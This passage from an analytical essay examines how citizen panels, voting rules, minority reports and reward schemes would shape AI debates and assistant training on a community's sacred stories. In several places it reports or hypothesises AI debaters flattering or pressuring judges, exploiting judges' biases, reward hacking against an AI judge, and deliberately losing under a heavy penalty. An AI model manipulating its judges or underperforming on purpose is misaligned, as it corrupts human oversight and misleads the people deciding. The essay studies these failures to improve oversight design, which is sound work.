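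Panels in Arizona and Massachusetts in 2016 and in California in 2018 dropped the vote counts, and the whole panel listed the strongest reasons on both sides. The Massachusetts panel listed the new regulatory and police jobs that legal marijuana would create as a reason to vote for it and as a reason to vote against it. This format gives voters both cases, but for the sacred stories it would hide both A's win and the community's opposition.

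*Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* (2021) reports surveys of Oregon voters before the 2010 election, including phone surveys of a new sample of at least 200 people in each of the last nine weeks. Voters who read the statements knew more about both measures afterwards and were much less inclined to support either. This shift was towards the panel majority's position on Measure 73, but towards that of the 11 dissenters on Measure 74.

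This is the closest thing to evidence that a published dissent can persuade people, but the dissenters' statement may not have been the cause. On the same page, 23 of the 24 panellists agreed that the measure was unclear about regulation and enforcement, which alone would put off many readers. People who read the pamphlet closely may also differ from those who don't. Most voters didn't know that the panel existed and never read its statements.

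### Is a separate report better than pressure to agree?

Under a consensus rule such as East Belgium's, a panellist who disagrees has to persuade the others, give in or hold up the panel. The right to write a dissent gives them another option. Outnumbered AI judges changed their answers about twice as often when their panel had to reach consensus, and a human panellist who expects to publish a dissent probably has less reason to give in. The majority also benefits, because it can finish its work without wearing anyone down.

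A dissent also keeps an argument available for people who decide later. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. His opinion had no effect at the time, but lawyers who fought segregation drew on it for decades, until the court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Most dissents never have this influence, and a small community would not want to wait 58 years. But an AI company can reopen a decision about its assistant far more easily than a court can overturn a precedent, as long as there is a written record of why the decision might be wrong.

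Critics worry that publishing a dissent weakens the recommendation, since a government that dislikes the recommendation can quote the dissenters. Readers in Oregon did move away from the majority's position on Measure 74. But if they moved because they had learned something true about the measure, publishing the dissent served them better than leaving it out would have. The French report described the opposition in full and still had the support of 92 percent of the panel's members. An AI company that wants a panel's verdict to look final has more reason than the public to dislike published dissent.

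Separate reports may also reward people for holding out. The reward is small when the report is only text, since a holdout gains a few paragraphs and no votes, but it is much larger if the report can delay the decision. Equal space can make a tiny minority look larger than it is. The three supporters of Measure 73 listed six reasons and the 21 opponents listed four, so a reader who skipped the counts might have thought the panel was evenly split. Printing the vote above each statement, as Oregon did, seems enough to prevent this.

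The most serious problem for the community is that only panelists can write the report, and a random panel of 100 often includes no community member. If everyone on such a panel favoured A, Oregon's format would lead it to print "No panelist took this position" under B's heading. That would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about the community's views. To avoid this, organisers could invite the community's institutions to submit a statement and print it next to the verdict, with a note on how many community members sat on the panel. A panel may well take such a statement seriously, as South Australia's nuclear waste jury reportedly did.

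An AI debate already produces a case for both sides, because Debater B has to argue against A. But the transcript can't show which of B's arguments convinced real people, or what both debaters got wrong. A minority report could matter a great deal if it corrected the history of the collector's book, but would add little if it repeated B's closing statement.

### An AI that drafts the common statement

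In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a different way to handle disagreement, a system built at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion.

The system works with small groups. Each person writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program combines these rankings, much as in a ranked-ballot election, to find the best drafts. The members then rate these statements and write critiques of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to draft a revision.

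More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views were closer together after the process. Tessler and colleagues analyzed the texts and found that the successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

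These results suggest that written criticism from a minority can reach the final text, which is more than an appendix achieves. Because people write alone, the system also avoids some of the social pressure of a discussion. But it searches for wording that the group will endorse, and a group's views can converge by moving towards the majority's. For example, a statement on the sacred stories might praise respect for tradition and then allow the retelling. Outsiders might strongly endorse it, but a community member would see that praise had replaced the refusal.

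Small groups also leave small communities out. If organisers split the public at random into groups of five, only about 5 groups in 100 would include anyone from a community that makes up 1 percent of the population. In the other 95, the machine would have no opinion or critique from that community. The machine could be more useful after the vote, helping dissenters draft their own report, because by then they agree on the answer and differ mainly in their reasons.

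### What the record would show about the sacred stories

Suppose that the panel has ten community seats, everyone votes as in the invented case, and A wins. The table gives the average votes.

| | Divided | Broad majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel, A to B | 55–45 | 77.5–22.5 |
| Outsiders | 54–36 | 76.5–13.5 |
| Community members | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Community's share of the votes for B | 20% | 40% |

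The community's row shows that nine of its ten members present opposed the answer that would apply to their stories. Organisers can publish that row only if they record who belongs to the community, so they need to ask before the vote and explain why.

The bottom row shows that outsiders cast four out of five votes for B in the divided version. If all 45 dissenters drafted one report by majority, it might well be about the dangers of AI systems that discuss religion, with a paragraph on the community at the end. If the community had one seat instead of ten, its member would be one of about 41 dissenters. Organisers should therefore allow more than one minority report, as the Victoria-Saanich assembly did, and let the community members write theirs separately.

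Recording panellists' community membership can expose how they voted. If a community has only one member on the panel, publishing its vote count reveals that person's vote. If it has ten and only one favoured A, the count doesn't name that member, but neighbours may guess. The organisers could withhold the count when the group is very small, but that would remove the information where the community is weakest. The best option is probably to ask members beforehand whether they accept publication.

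### A second hearing

Organisers could decide in advance that a certain pattern of dissent suspends the verdict and leads to another debate. But if any ten signatures were enough, the rule would apply in both versions of the case, because even the broad majority leaves about 16 dissenters on a proportional panel. Almost every contested question would need two hearings.

A better trigger counts only the votes of panel members from the affected community. Suppose a second hearing follows when at least seven of the community's ten panel members vote against the winning answer. If 90 percent of the community opposes that answer, this happens about 99 times in 100. If the community is evenly split, it happens by chance 17 times in 100. With only two community seats and a rule that both must object, the figures are 81 and 25, so the smaller group misses more real opposition and raises more false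 alarms.

Repeating the debate in front of a similar panel would be pointless, since A would almost always win again. The organisers could instead require both debaters to answer the community's report in front of a new panel, which would judge whether A's case still holds. If the first verdict rested on a factual mistake, the second panel might well choose B. Otherwise A would probably win again, and the community would have gained a delay and a public answer to its objection.

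Dissenters can only ask for a new review unless a rule entitles them to one. When an Irish parliamentary committee reported on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, three members who opposed abortion refused to sign, published a minority report and called for a new citizens' assembly, according to The Irish Times' *New citizens' assembly sought by three members of Eighth committee*. Ireland went ahead with a referendum in 2018, and about two thirds of voters voted to remove the ban.

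A guaranteed second hearing rewards holding out because it gives the losing side more time. The reward is larger when the default already favours that side, as it does when the assistant doesn't retell the stories until the matter is settled. Allowing only one extra hearing, within a fixed number of months, keeps the reward small.

### A condition on the winning answer

The panel could also uphold A's win but use the minority report to add conditions. In France, some members saw the opponents' five arguments as warnings to heed if the law changed. A panel on sacred stories might let the assistant retell them but require it to tell users that most community members on the panel objected, and to direct users to the community's own account.

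Fewer of the winning side's supporters have to agree to a condition than it seems. Suppose a panel has one community seat and all of B's supporters back the condition as better than nothing. In the divided version, where A won 59 to 41, ten of A's supporters would have to agree to it for a majority. In the broad majority version, 35 of A's 84 supporters would. Changing the verdict would take just as many people, but they would have to give up the answer they prefer, while to pass the condition they would only have to accept a notice attached to that answer.

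Some of B's supporters might refuse because they think a notice makes a wrong look respectable. The wording also needs checking, because a strong enough condition would reverse the result. If the assistant could retell the stories only "with the community's permission", B's answer would have won. Organisers could ask both debaters to confirm, before the panel votes, that A's answer still stands with the condition added.

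### A training signal that keeps the split

Recorded dissent is also data. When developers train a model to imitate the panel's judgements, they can record only that A won, or they can keep the vote share. Most reward models express a preference between two answers as a gap between their scores. If a share p of the panel prefers A, the gap that fits the votes is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the whole population in the divided version, p is 0.595 and the gap is 0.38. In the broad majority version, the gap is 1.68. If the developers record only the winner, p is 1 whether the win was narrow or large, and the formula has no finite answer, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

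Even if the public's split is preserved at first, the next stage of training can exaggerate it. As in MaxMin-RLHF, training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original system. If the system started out equally likely to give either answer, its odds of choosing A end up as exp((r_A − r_B) / β), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. With β at 1, the system chooses A 59.5 percent of the time, the same share as the public. Weakening the penalty raises this to 87 percent at a β of 0.2 and 98 percent at 0.1.

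The vote shares are more useful when developers keep them separately for each group. In the divided version, the gap is 0.41 among outsiders and −2.20 in the community. The opposite signs show that a majority's preference is about to override a small group's strong opposition, which the single figure of 0.38 hides. A developer could train the system to detect such cases and, for example, tell the user about the disagreement or pass the question to a new panel. On parking fees, where the community would probably agree with everyone else, both gaps would have the same sign and the assistant could answer directly.

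The scores don't record reasons, so the training data should also include the written reports. A system trained only on the scores might learn that the community objects to the retelling and then make up an explanation when a user asks why.

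## What AI debaters would learn under each rule

A developer can use a panel's votes to train the debaters as well as the assistant. The voting rule then determines which debater's moves training reinforces, so a rule that organisers chose to protect the community also affects how the two AI systems learn to argue about it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on debates about code and logic, describes the basic incentive. An expert who is paid according to how good an answer looks to a non-expert does best by being as persuasive as possible to that non-expert. Persuasive answers are sometimes better, but the pay doesn't depend on that. With a panel, the voting rule determines how many non-experts a debater has to persuade, and which ones.

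Nobody seems to have trained debaters on the verdicts of a citizen panel, so claims about what they would learn under each rule are inferred from the invented vote shares and from experiments with other kinds of judges. The developer would probably apply the rule to votes predicted by a simulated panel.

### Debaters that know their judge

The closest experiment on questions of value had no human judges. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral scenarios. They put each question five times to four AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then asked it again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model gave inconsistent answers, which left 145, and treated a model's consistent answer as its own view.

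Before a debate, the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's own view, then let the model choose which side to defend. In one case, the model had put duty above revenge, and they described the judge as a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like, but they rarely abandoned their own view when the researchers described no judge.

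If a debater could choose its answer to the sacred stories question and knew that most panellists favoured retelling, it might well choose A for that reason alone. Organisers can prevent this by assigning sides. They can also keep the panel's make-up from the debaters, much as Carro and colleagues (2026) withheld the judges' beliefs. Even with both precautions, a debater could still learn what a typical panel likes over thousands of debates.

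In the 2025 debates, a weaker AI model told to stay objective acted as judge. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. In experiments, Debaters A and B are often two copies of one model. If that model leans towards A's position, Debater A starts with an advantage, and swapping the copies doesn't remove it. Organisers could measure this leaning beforehand, by the same repeated questioning, and publish it.

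The 2025 judge also chose the same answer to a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior views explain much of this consistency. If people behave similarly, who sits on the panel matters more than what the debaters say. People might behave differently, since this was a single AI judge that had already been trained on a great deal of human opinion.

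### Simple majority and extra seats

Under simple majority rule, Debater A needs 51 votes. On a panel with one community seat, winning over every member of the community would add 0.9 votes to A's average, while winning over one outsider in a hundred would add 0.99. Training would therefore give A almost no reason to answer the community's objection unless the answer also persuaded outsiders.

A would still have to answer the elders' refusal if it swayed outsiders. But B also gets most of its votes from outsiders, so B would probably learn to present the refusal in whatever form appeals to them, such as a copyright dispute or one more reason to distrust AI companies. The community's actual reasons, such as a rule about who may hear a story and when, might never come up.

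Ten community seats would change this a little. Winning over the whole community would then bring A nine votes, as many as winning over one in ten outsiders. The debaters would have some reason to speak to the community, although outsiders would still hold 90 of the 100 votes.

### An 80 percent threshold

A threshold makes A's task harder and makes it easier to defend the default. Suppose the assistant currently doesn't retell the stories. In the broad majority version, B starts with about 16 votes and needs 21. B only has to convince five more people that A hasn't made its case, not that the community should control its stories. If abstentions count against A, those five can simply abstain. I expect B to learn to raise doubts, because that is easier than defending a position.

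Training on mathematics problems gives some idea of how strong a doubter's position can be. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about research at Google DeepMind, describes debates in which one AI system proposes a solution and another criticises it. An AI judge decides whether the solution is right, and its decision is used directly as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. Adding a critic made accuracy level off above that peak, which closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the real answers.

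The critic had an advantage because it saw the solution first and could fit its criticism to it. It also learned to sway the judge in ways that had little to do with the mathematics. In early runs, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see the advantage partly as the method working as intended, because a solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win. Organisers who pair an 80 percent threshold with a reversible default want much the same thing. But the researchers had an answer key that let them see when the critic had gone too far, whereas nobody could check the doubts about values that way in the case of the sacred stories.

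Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and keep only the first system's opening answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies before then. But a hundred citizens would still remember after the debate what A or B told them about the community, so a false claim that is harmless in training could do a lot of harm in front of a panel.

Letting A reply is a partial remedy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the post, also tested a weakened judge. When the first system could answer the criticism, training with the weak judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge and no reply. Similarly, prosecutors in American federal trials carry the burden of proof and also speak last. But speaking last is itself an advantage. When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiment on values, the second speaker won far more often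 than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. If B defends the default and also speaks last, A has two handicaps, when organisers may have intended only one.

UK AISI has proposed a debate method with a similar deliberate handicap. One debater argues that a statement is true and the other tries to refute it. The method assumes that human judges answer a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and nobody knows which. So the refuting debater may choose up to that fraction of the questions and change the judges' answers to them. With perfect play, the first debater wins only if its argument survives every such change. An 80 percent rule resembles this, because A's win has to survive up to 20 panellists voting the other way.

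The two methods guard against different mistakes, though. The threshold allows for 20 people getting a question wrong when 80 get it right, while UK AISI's method allows for questions that all the judges get wrong. A panel would meet the threshold even if everyone on it wrongly believed that the elders approved the collector's book.

Somebody also has to choose ε. In the discussion below the proposal, a reader asked how anyone could check ε without known answers. Someone replied with the suggestion of raising it until the method stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little, but called this option less than amazing. For a panel, the equivalent would be to raise the threshold until too many debates end undecided, which would not show whether the community is safe.

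### Separate approval

Suppose A needs a majority of the whole panel and also 13 votes from a separate panel of 25 community members. Those 25 people would then matter far more to both debaters. If every voter were equally likely to vote either way, each community member would decide their own panel's result about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for each member of the panel of 100.

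This could greatly improve the debate. Debater A would have to find out what the community objects to and answer it, rather than vaguely praise tradition. Debater B would gain by describing the community's reasons accurately, since 25 people who know them are listening. Community members are likely to hold it against either debater if they get the stories wrong.

It also invites flattery and pressure. The 2025 models picked sides to suit a described judge, and a debater trained before many small, known groups could learn to praise each one's wisdom. It could also learn to suggest that a refusal would turn the public against the community. An outsider can dismiss that suggestion more easily than one of 25 people whose neighbours will live with the result. Organisers could have both panels watch the same debate and allow no private messages to either, so that outsiders can judge everything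 a debater says to the community. They should also keep the ballot secret.

Separate approval lets B ignore everyone outside the community, just as majority rule lets A ignore the community. B needs only 13 of the 25 community votes to stop A and starts with about 22, so B has no reason to explain anything to the public. Outsiders would then see their vote overruled without having heard a good case for overruling it.

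### How much persuasion is worth

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can sway human judges. They gave 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common bias in human judgement. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Votes moved towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14.

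That figure may not hold in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which could inflate the effect. They also manipulated one side at a time, and two debaters with the same skills might cancel each other out. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training might make the effect larger.

The table shows A's chance of winning in the invented case with opinion as it stands, with one more vote on average, and after an 8.6-point shift towards B.

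| Rule | Version | As opinion stands | One more vote for A | 8.6 points towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one community seat | Divided | 97% | 98% | 53% |
| Simple majority, ten community seats | Divided | 83% | 88% | 19% |
| 80 percent, one community seat | Broad majority | 90% | 94% | 18% |
| 80 percent, ten community seats | Broad majority | 29% | 40% | under 1% |
| Separate approval, 25 community voters | Either | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

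Rhetoric helps a debater when the vote is already near the threshold. An 80 percent threshold is close to the share of votes a popular answer gets, so in the broad majority version B's rhetoric helps a great deal. Under simple majority rule, A would still win almost every time despite the same 8.6-point effect.

Separate approval is hard to shift in this case because so few of the community's members favour A. Even if opinion moved 8.6 points towards A, the chance of A getting at least 13 of the 25 votes would be only about 2 in 10,000. In a community where 45 percent of members favoured A, though, the same shift would raise A's chance of approval from 31 to 64 percent.

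The figures near 0 and 100 percent also matter for training, because a debater that wins or loses regardless of what it says learns nothing from the result. Under simple majority rule in the broad majority version, B would get the same reward for a careful account of the elders' refusal as for nonsense. Debaters would therefore learn least about arguing well for a small group from the debates in which the public is most united against it.

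### Minority reports and rewards

A minority report changes none of this if the reward depends only on the verdict. If A wins 84 to 16, training strengthens whatever A did, even if the community writes a dissent. The report could still help if developers gave it to the debaters in later debates, but training would reward the debaters for using it only if it helped them win votes.

Developers could put dissent into the reward instead. Let d be the share of community panellists who vote against the winner, and let λ be the weight that the developer gives to their dissent. A win then earns

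1 − λd,

and a loss earns 0. For A, d is 0.9. With λ at 0.5, winning earns A 0.55, which is still much better than losing, so A would keep trying to win while gaining something from each community member it persuades. If λ is above about 1.11, a win earns less than a loss. A can't change the answer it has to defend, so it would learn to lose on purpose. A heavy penalty makes more sense for the assistant, which can choose a different answer, than for a debater with an assigned side.

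A debater can also lower d by making people reluctant to record a dissent, without addressing anyone's objection. Developers should therefore count d from the secret vote rather than from the number of people who sign a report.

### Scoring a debate without a verdict

Under an 80 percent rule, the divided version ends with about 59 votes for A, 41 for B and no verdict, but the developer still has to give each debater a reward. The table lists five ways to do this, assuming that a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and B defends the default.

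| An undecided debate counts as | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A loss for both | 0 | 0 |
| A draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A win for the default's defender | 0 | 1 |
| Each side's share of all votes | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| The average of its share among outsiders and its share in the community | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Giving both sides 0 when neither reaches 80 votes can defeat the purpose of debate. B has practically no chance of reaching 80, so it gets 0 whether A wins or falls short and has no reason to expose the flaws in A's case. Counting the debate as a draw keeps the game zero-sum, because B then earns 0.5 by stopping A.

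Counting the result as a win for the default's defender matches what happens to the stories, since the default stays in place. It also gives B the most reward for only raising doubts. If B defended the default in every training debate, the system in that role would learn little besides how to object. Developers could switch the default between training debates, so that each debater has to make a positive case in half of them.

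Vote shares reward every extra vote equally, wherever the threshold is set. One open problem AISI lists is whether small changes to a debate produce drastically different outcomes. A threshold makes this likely, because A earns nothing for 79 votes and a full win for 80. Vote shares remove that jump and also give B something to gain in lopsided debates. But they reward plain popularity. A earns 0.595 for a case that the rule has just rejected, and a community with one seat accounts for 0.01 of the reward.

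Averaging the two groups' shares fixes that. Each group supplies half of the reward, so A earns more than B only when its support in the two groups adds up to more than 100 percent, which is also the condition for winning under group-informed consensus. In the broad majority version, A gets 0.475 and B gets 0.525, so either could earn more by winning votes from outsiders or from the community. But the method needs enough community voters. With only one, A's reward in the divided version would be 0.8 or 0.3, depending on that person's vote. With 25, it would usually stay within about 0.03 of the average. This seems to me the best of the five rules for training, even if the organisers use a stricter rule for the actual decision.

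A rehearing postpones the reward until a new panel has voted, and it helps A, which only has to succeed once. On a panel with ten community seats in the broad majority version, A reaches 80 votes 29 percent of the time. If a second independent panel votes after the first failure, A's chance rises to 50 percent, and a third panel raises it to 64 percent. B might learn to hold an argument back for the next hearing, when A would have less time to answer it. A's growing chance is another reason to allow only one extra hearing.

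### When panellists share a mistake

Whatever the reward rule, a hundred people may be harder to fool than one, depending on whether they make the same errors. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, explained that debaters can exploit a judge who makes systematic errors by steering the argument towards whatever the judge doesn't see well. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, but combining votes can amplify an error that comes from a shared bias.

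Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata that argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The results from Carro's own panels of identical AI judges were consistent with the warning, since majority voting preserved the majority's false belief and larger panels didn't help.

The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original version assumes that voters are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, are not influenced by one another or any outside factor, and choose between two options. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter. But if each of 101 independent panellists has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

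This could easily happen with a small community. Whether the elders agreed to the collector's book is a factual question, but most outsiders have never met anyone from the community, and many may assume that a published book had permission. If the debate leaves each outsider with a 40 percent chance of answering correctly, adding more outsiders makes the panel less likely to reach the correct answer.

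The panellists also watch the same debate, so their errors have a common cause. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of AI systems solve problems, gives a formula for how much this reduces the value of a large group. If n voters have correlation γ, their vote share varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 100 is worth about nine independent people and a panel of 40 about eight. The real correlation on a citizen panel is unknown, but at that level the 60 extra seats would add hardly anything.

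*Odds Law* also shows that if some circumstance pushes every voter's chance of being right below one half, the majority gets those cases wrong however many people vote. Suppose that in three debates out of ten neither debater mentions the elders' refusal, and most panellists then assume that the elders agreed. About 30 percent of panels would get this fact wrong, whether they had 40 members or 4,000. Running several separate debates would make it more likely that at least one mentioned the refusal.

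Under simple majority rule, A gains by steering the debate away from the elders' refusal, perhaps towards libraries and free access to knowledge, which are more familiar to outsiders. B has a reason to bring the refusal back up if B knows about it and mentioning it changes votes. Debate should therefore correct simple ignorance more often than a single AI adviser would, but it does much less about indifference. If outsiders hear about the refusal and don't care, B learns to talk about something else.

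Indifference isn't an error in the jury theorem's sense, so the analysis of juries applies only by analogy to the question of how much the elders' refusal should count. The analogy still favours extra seats and separate approval over a higher threshold, because only the first two bring in people who are unlikely to share the outsiders' blind spots.

A simulated panel makes the problem worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that AI judges share training data and model families, so their mistakes need not be independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries judged 89.61 percent of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models made most of the same mistakes. If a developer simulated all 100 panellists with one model, every panellist would rely on the same idea of what the community thinks. Before training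 any debater on such a panel, the developer should compare the community votes it predicts with the votes of real members.

### The verdicts side by side

Combining ten community seats with an 80 percent threshold changes the debaters' incentives as well as the verdicts. In the broad majority version, A averages 77.5 votes and misses the threshold by two or three. Nine of the 22 or so opponents are community members, so A could win by persuading three of them. This gives A a good reason to answer the community without giving the community a veto. In the divided version, A is 25 votes short, so the debaters would go back to concentrating on outsiders.

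If community members held ten seats and their separate approval were required, A would need 51 votes from the whole panel and at least six of those ten members' votes. The other panellists would hear from the members in the discussions, which a separate panel of 25 doesn't guarantee. But the debaters would have only ten people to flatter or pressure, and the other panellists would know who those ten were.

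The table below gives the usual result when the panel splits as in the invented case and nobody changes sides. "Off" means the assistant doesn't retell the stories before the debate, and "on" means it does. "Approval for A only" means the assistant may retell the stories only if both the panel and the community choose A, whatever it did before. Most of these results are close to certain. The least certain are those for ten seats with a threshold in the broad majority version, where A would still win about 29 panels in 100.

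| Rule | Divided, off | Divided, on | Broad majority, off | Broad majority, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one community seat | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues |
| Simple majority, ten community seats | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues |
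| 80 percent threshold, one community seat | No verdict, no retelling | No verdict, retelling continues | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues |
| Separate approval for A only | A fails, no retelling | A fails, retelling stops | A fails, no retelling | A fails, retelling stops |
| Separate approval for either answer | No verdict, no retelling | No verdict, retelling continues | No verdict, no retelling | No verdict, retelling continues |
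| Simple majority with a minority report | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues | A wins, retelling begins | A wins, retelling continues |
| Ten community seats and an 80 percent threshold | No verdict, no retelling | No verdict, retelling continues | No verdict, no retelling | No verdict, retelling continues |
| Ten community seats and separate approval for A only | A fails, no retelling | A fails, retelling stops | A fails, no retelling | A fails, retelling stops |
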